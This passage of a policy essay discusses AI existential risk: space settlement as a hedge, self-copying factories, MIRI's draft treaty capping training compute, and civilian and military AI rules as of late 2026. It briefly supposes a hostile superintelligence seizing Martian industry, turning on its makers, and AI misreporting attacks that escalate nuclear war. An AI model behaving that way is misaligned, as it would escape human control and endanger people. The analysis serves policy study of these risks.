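Less capable AI could do part of the work. Turyshev wants robots to prepare shelter and power before anyone arrives, and automatic systems to control the air. One reason is that crews may land in poor condition. After about six months in orbit, 15 astronauts had worse mobility, balance and hand coordination, and their mobility had nearly recovered after around 30 days back on Earth. The first settlers would therefore depend on machines from the moment they landed. If those machines ran on the same AI that had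 turned against people on Earth, the settlers would be in danger too.

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the space engineer Alex Ellery proposes a much faster way to build industry in space, using machines that copy themselves. If a 100-tonne factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and every factory kept doing the same, their total mass would pass 30,000 tonnes in about 17 years, ignoring wear, or in less than nine if each copy took only one year. Earth would still have to send whatever the factories could not make, such as advanced chips, and the amount needed would double each time the number of factories did.

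Ellery cites the idea that AI is the Great Filter as a reason to develop space technology quickly. But he also argues that self-copying machines need AI that is capable enough to run them and too limited to do harm. He doubts that language models will lead to ASI, because they do not sense or act on the physical world. For spacecraft he prefers systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and connect their symbols to physical things. But he suggests that such systems might offer a route to ASI, which could compete with humans for resources, so on his account the AI best suited to building settlements may also be the kind most likely to become dangerous.

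If machines could build a settlement with little human help, they would have passed the threshold Ivliev describes, after which AI can maintain an industry away from its home planet. A hostile ASI on Earth would then have mines and factories on Mars to take over. Robots that needed people or parts from Earth would be less useful to it, but they would also leave the settlers dependent on Earth.

AI may move into space well before settlers do. The US communications regulator has approved a SpaceX plan for up to a million satellites that would form an AI data centre in low Earth orbit. Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports that the satellites would run on nearly constant sunlight, shed heat through radiating panels and communicate with each other by laser. The European Southern Observatory objects that they would damage astronomy and change the night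 sky for everyone.

Even with approval, SpaceX may not build all of the satellites. A million would take more than 38,000 launches at 26 per launch, the number Starship carried in November. The network would also stay close to Earth, so it would not put AI on Mars. But revenue from AI satellites could pay for more rockets and make settlement cheaper, while the same rockets would launch more computing power for AI. Spending more on launches, as Garrett recommends, could therefore speed up both settlement and AI.

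### What delaying superintelligence would buy

Delaying ASI would help settlement only if the delay lasted until a settlement could survive without Earth. If ASI would otherwise arrive in 2030 and an independent settlement could be ready in 2070, the delay would have to last 40 years. After a ten-year delay, the settlement would still be 30 years from independence, and its people would probably die once supplies from Earth stopped. But ten more years of research on controlling AI could reduce the danger even if nobody ever left Earth.

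The rules would also have to specify which AI to delay. Suppose a settlement would take 40 years with today's AI, and 20 years with much more capable systems that are not yet superintelligent. Allowing those systems would halve the wait, but it would reduce the total danger only if the yearly chance of catastrophe less than doubled. If they raised that chance from 0.1% to 0.5%, the total would rise from about 4% over 40 years to almost 10% over 20. Specialised AI for mining or life support might give some of the benefit at less risk. Ellery's argument suggests that this would be hardest for the general-purpose robots that would help most.

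Delaying ASI would not make the finished settlement any safer from an ASI that could reach it. It also would not prevent a nuclear war that less advanced AI escalates. Such a war could break out at any time in the decades before settlers could live without Earth.

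## Regulating AI, including its military uses

Garrett wants governments to quickly adopt strict national and international rules for AI, including its military uses. He wants the rules to guard against existential risks (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) while keeping the benefits of AI. He does not say what the rules should forbid, who should check compliance, or what should happen to a country or company that breaks them.

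Garrett argues that AI is hard to regulate partly because countries differ in culture, economy and priorities, and so want different rules. In The Conversation, he argues that governments are reluctant to restrict military AI because early users of AI gain an advantage over their rivals, especially in war. He expects some governments to cheat on any agreement, rogue organisations to ignore it, and the technology to keep advancing faster than the law. AI researchers would also be hard to supervise because there are so many of them, working in so many fields. Garrett concludes that regulation will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve".

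Calling for regulation is pointless if regulation is impossible. Even if it is only very difficult, Garrett has set a goal without a plan, and a government that fully agreed with him would still not know what law to pass. His list of obstacles is still useful, because any plan would have to overcome them.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects ASI built with present methods to kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty that would stop anyone from building ASI until people knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a worldwide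 limit on the computation that goes into an AI system, but left creating an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

MIRI's draft also limits computation, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It measures computation in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²², a developer would not need permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them much further.

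Inspectors could check compliance with these limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a registered facility. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would then show whether anyone was training a forbidden model. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

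The treaty could begin with only the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Losing access to these is a serious threat while the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the lithography machines they require. The threat will become less serious as China builds its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues think rules in one country would achieve little, since an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

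Intelligence agencies could probably find secret data centres with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Based on their figures for 16 chips, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. A training run a hundred times larger would take it more than three years, so a low limit leaves time to catch cheats before they far exceed it. Whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum, and a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

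The inspections have a large gap, however, because each one requires the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. The two countries would also watch each other with satellites and other intelligence, which neither could obstruct. This might reveal a huge data centre, but it would be much less useful for finding a small one inside a military base.

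To help the law keep up with the technology, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. This is much faster than an ordinary treaty amendment, but keeping the change would still require two rivals to agree about a technical danger within a month.

**Research that is too widespread to police.** Limits on computation would soon fail if research continued, because developers have been learning to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would, after t years, take

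10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

After a little over four years this would be 10²², which 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Garrett worries about the size of the research community, but Scher and colleagues reply that only about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are essential. Governments could interview these people and monitor where they work. That is more practical than watching everyone who uses AI, but it would not reliably catch a small group that found a new method that needs only ordinary computers.

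The treaty would cover military data centres, with fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. This might make the treaty acceptable to armed forces, but it would also give their rivals less assurance. More importantly, the treaty limits the training of new models but does not stop armies from using existing ones, so a government could obey every article and still let AI choose targets. The draft therefore addresses in detail the risk of an ASI turning on its makers, but does little about the risk of AI escalating a war.

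The treaty's penalties could make war more likely. If talks and sanctions failed, members could sabotage a country's AI projects, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to this. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that Garrett fears.

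The draft treaty will also become inadequate as models improve. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were not capable enough to speed up AI research much by themselves. If models can do that, inspectors must monitor how people use them as well as how they train new ones, which is harder and more intrusive. The AI Futures Project estimates that this speed-up has begun, so the treaty may already need these stricter controls. Its designers admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and suggest starting with hotlines, shared information and advance notice of large training runs.

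### Civilian rules in December 2026

No government has adopted anything close to MIRI's draft. In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law covers.

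Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. It will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might find a danger that a company had missed or hidden. The three laws address the danger Garrett sees in ASI mostly by making developers disclose what they are doing. A company that publishes its plans and reports its accidents on time can still build more powerful models.

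The European Union's AI Act covers far more than advanced models, and its history illustrates Garrett's complaint that law lags behind technology. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. That chapter has applied since August 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. The EU's code of practice for developers includes loss of human control among these risks, so this part of the Act addresses ASI. MIRI's draft would ban a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

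In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring and policing, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards only in October 2026. The last of the high-risk rules will not apply until August 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the changes mostly gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, so not all critics of the delay want stricter rules.

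International agreements have been weaker still. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, and MIRI's plan cannot begin without them.

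Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious request. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this would mean common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. Such a framework could supply the thresholds and inspectors that Garrett's proposal lacks. But Guterres cannot compel countries to agree, and he leaves office at the end of 2026. The American government has preferred a lighter approach. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for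 independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Military rules

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It might require a company to assess the risks of software that sorts job applications, but it would place no duties on an army that used AI to select targets.

The measure closest to Garrett's example of a nuclear war is a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides for no inspectors or penalties, and it covers only two of the nine countries with nuclear weapons. It also concerns only the final decision. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but would be relying on a false report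 with little time to check it. In his speech to the Security Council, Guterres went further and called the possible use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications "a recipe for catastrophe", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

Governments have spent much longer discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing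 to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. At the start of the week, most countries favoured negotiating a binding protocol. By two o'clock on the last morning, the draft proposed only to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions, and left open whether it would be binding. Russia still refused, and an hour and a half later "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but ABC News also reports that activists blamed both Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

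Consensus does not always prevent a ban. In 1995, before armies depended on blinding laser weapons, countries adopted a protocol against them under the same Convention. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of countries forbidding a dangerous technology in advance. Countries may be running out of time to do the same with autonomous weapons, since activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts.

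Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could write a treaty outside the Convention, as countries did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, though it still discouraged many other countries from using landmines. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might protect civilians in many wars, but it would do little to prevent the catastrophe Garrett fears if the largest military powers stayed out. Even if they joined, the treaty might not cover systems that only advise commanders, and those systems can also speed up a war.

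### Objections to strict global control

Some critics would not want a treaty like MIRI's even if governments could agree on it. It would give inspectors the power to read training code, track chips and question researchers, and a government could turn those powers against its opponents. It would also let Washington and Beijing decide what everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian abuse is a danger, but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that a private company would probably build the first ASI, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

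That reply assumes those people could control it. If they could not, the case for a treaty is stronger, because the alternative to intrusive government might be extinction. But if a secret project built ASI despite the treaty, people would have given up their privacy and still faced the danger.

Control would also deprive people of some of the benefits that Garrett wants to keep. Under MIRI's draft treaty, doctors and scientists could use existing models, and researchers could develop AI for particular purposes such as finding drugs, but nobody could build a much better general-purpose model, perhaps for decades. Whether this loss is justified depends mainly on how likely disaster is without the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction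 at 10% or more, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most of the researchers gave a lower figure. A halt could still be justified at 1%, but the case would depend much more on how well the treaty worked and how long it lasted.

Other critics would rather prepare society to withstand the harm AI might do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A country can improve its own hospitals and computer security without China's consent, which a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Even where defences would eventually succeed, attackers may strike before they are ready. Better vaccines and disease monitoring would help against the engineered virus in Garrett's scenario but, like quarantine in space, would not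 stop an ASI from switching to another weapon.

Resilience is more promising against a war that AI escalates, because people can slow down decisions without limiting AI research. Nuclear powers could keep fewer missiles ready for immediate launch, or require independent confirmation of an attack before responding. If leaders had hours instead of minutes to decide, they might discover an error by the AI.
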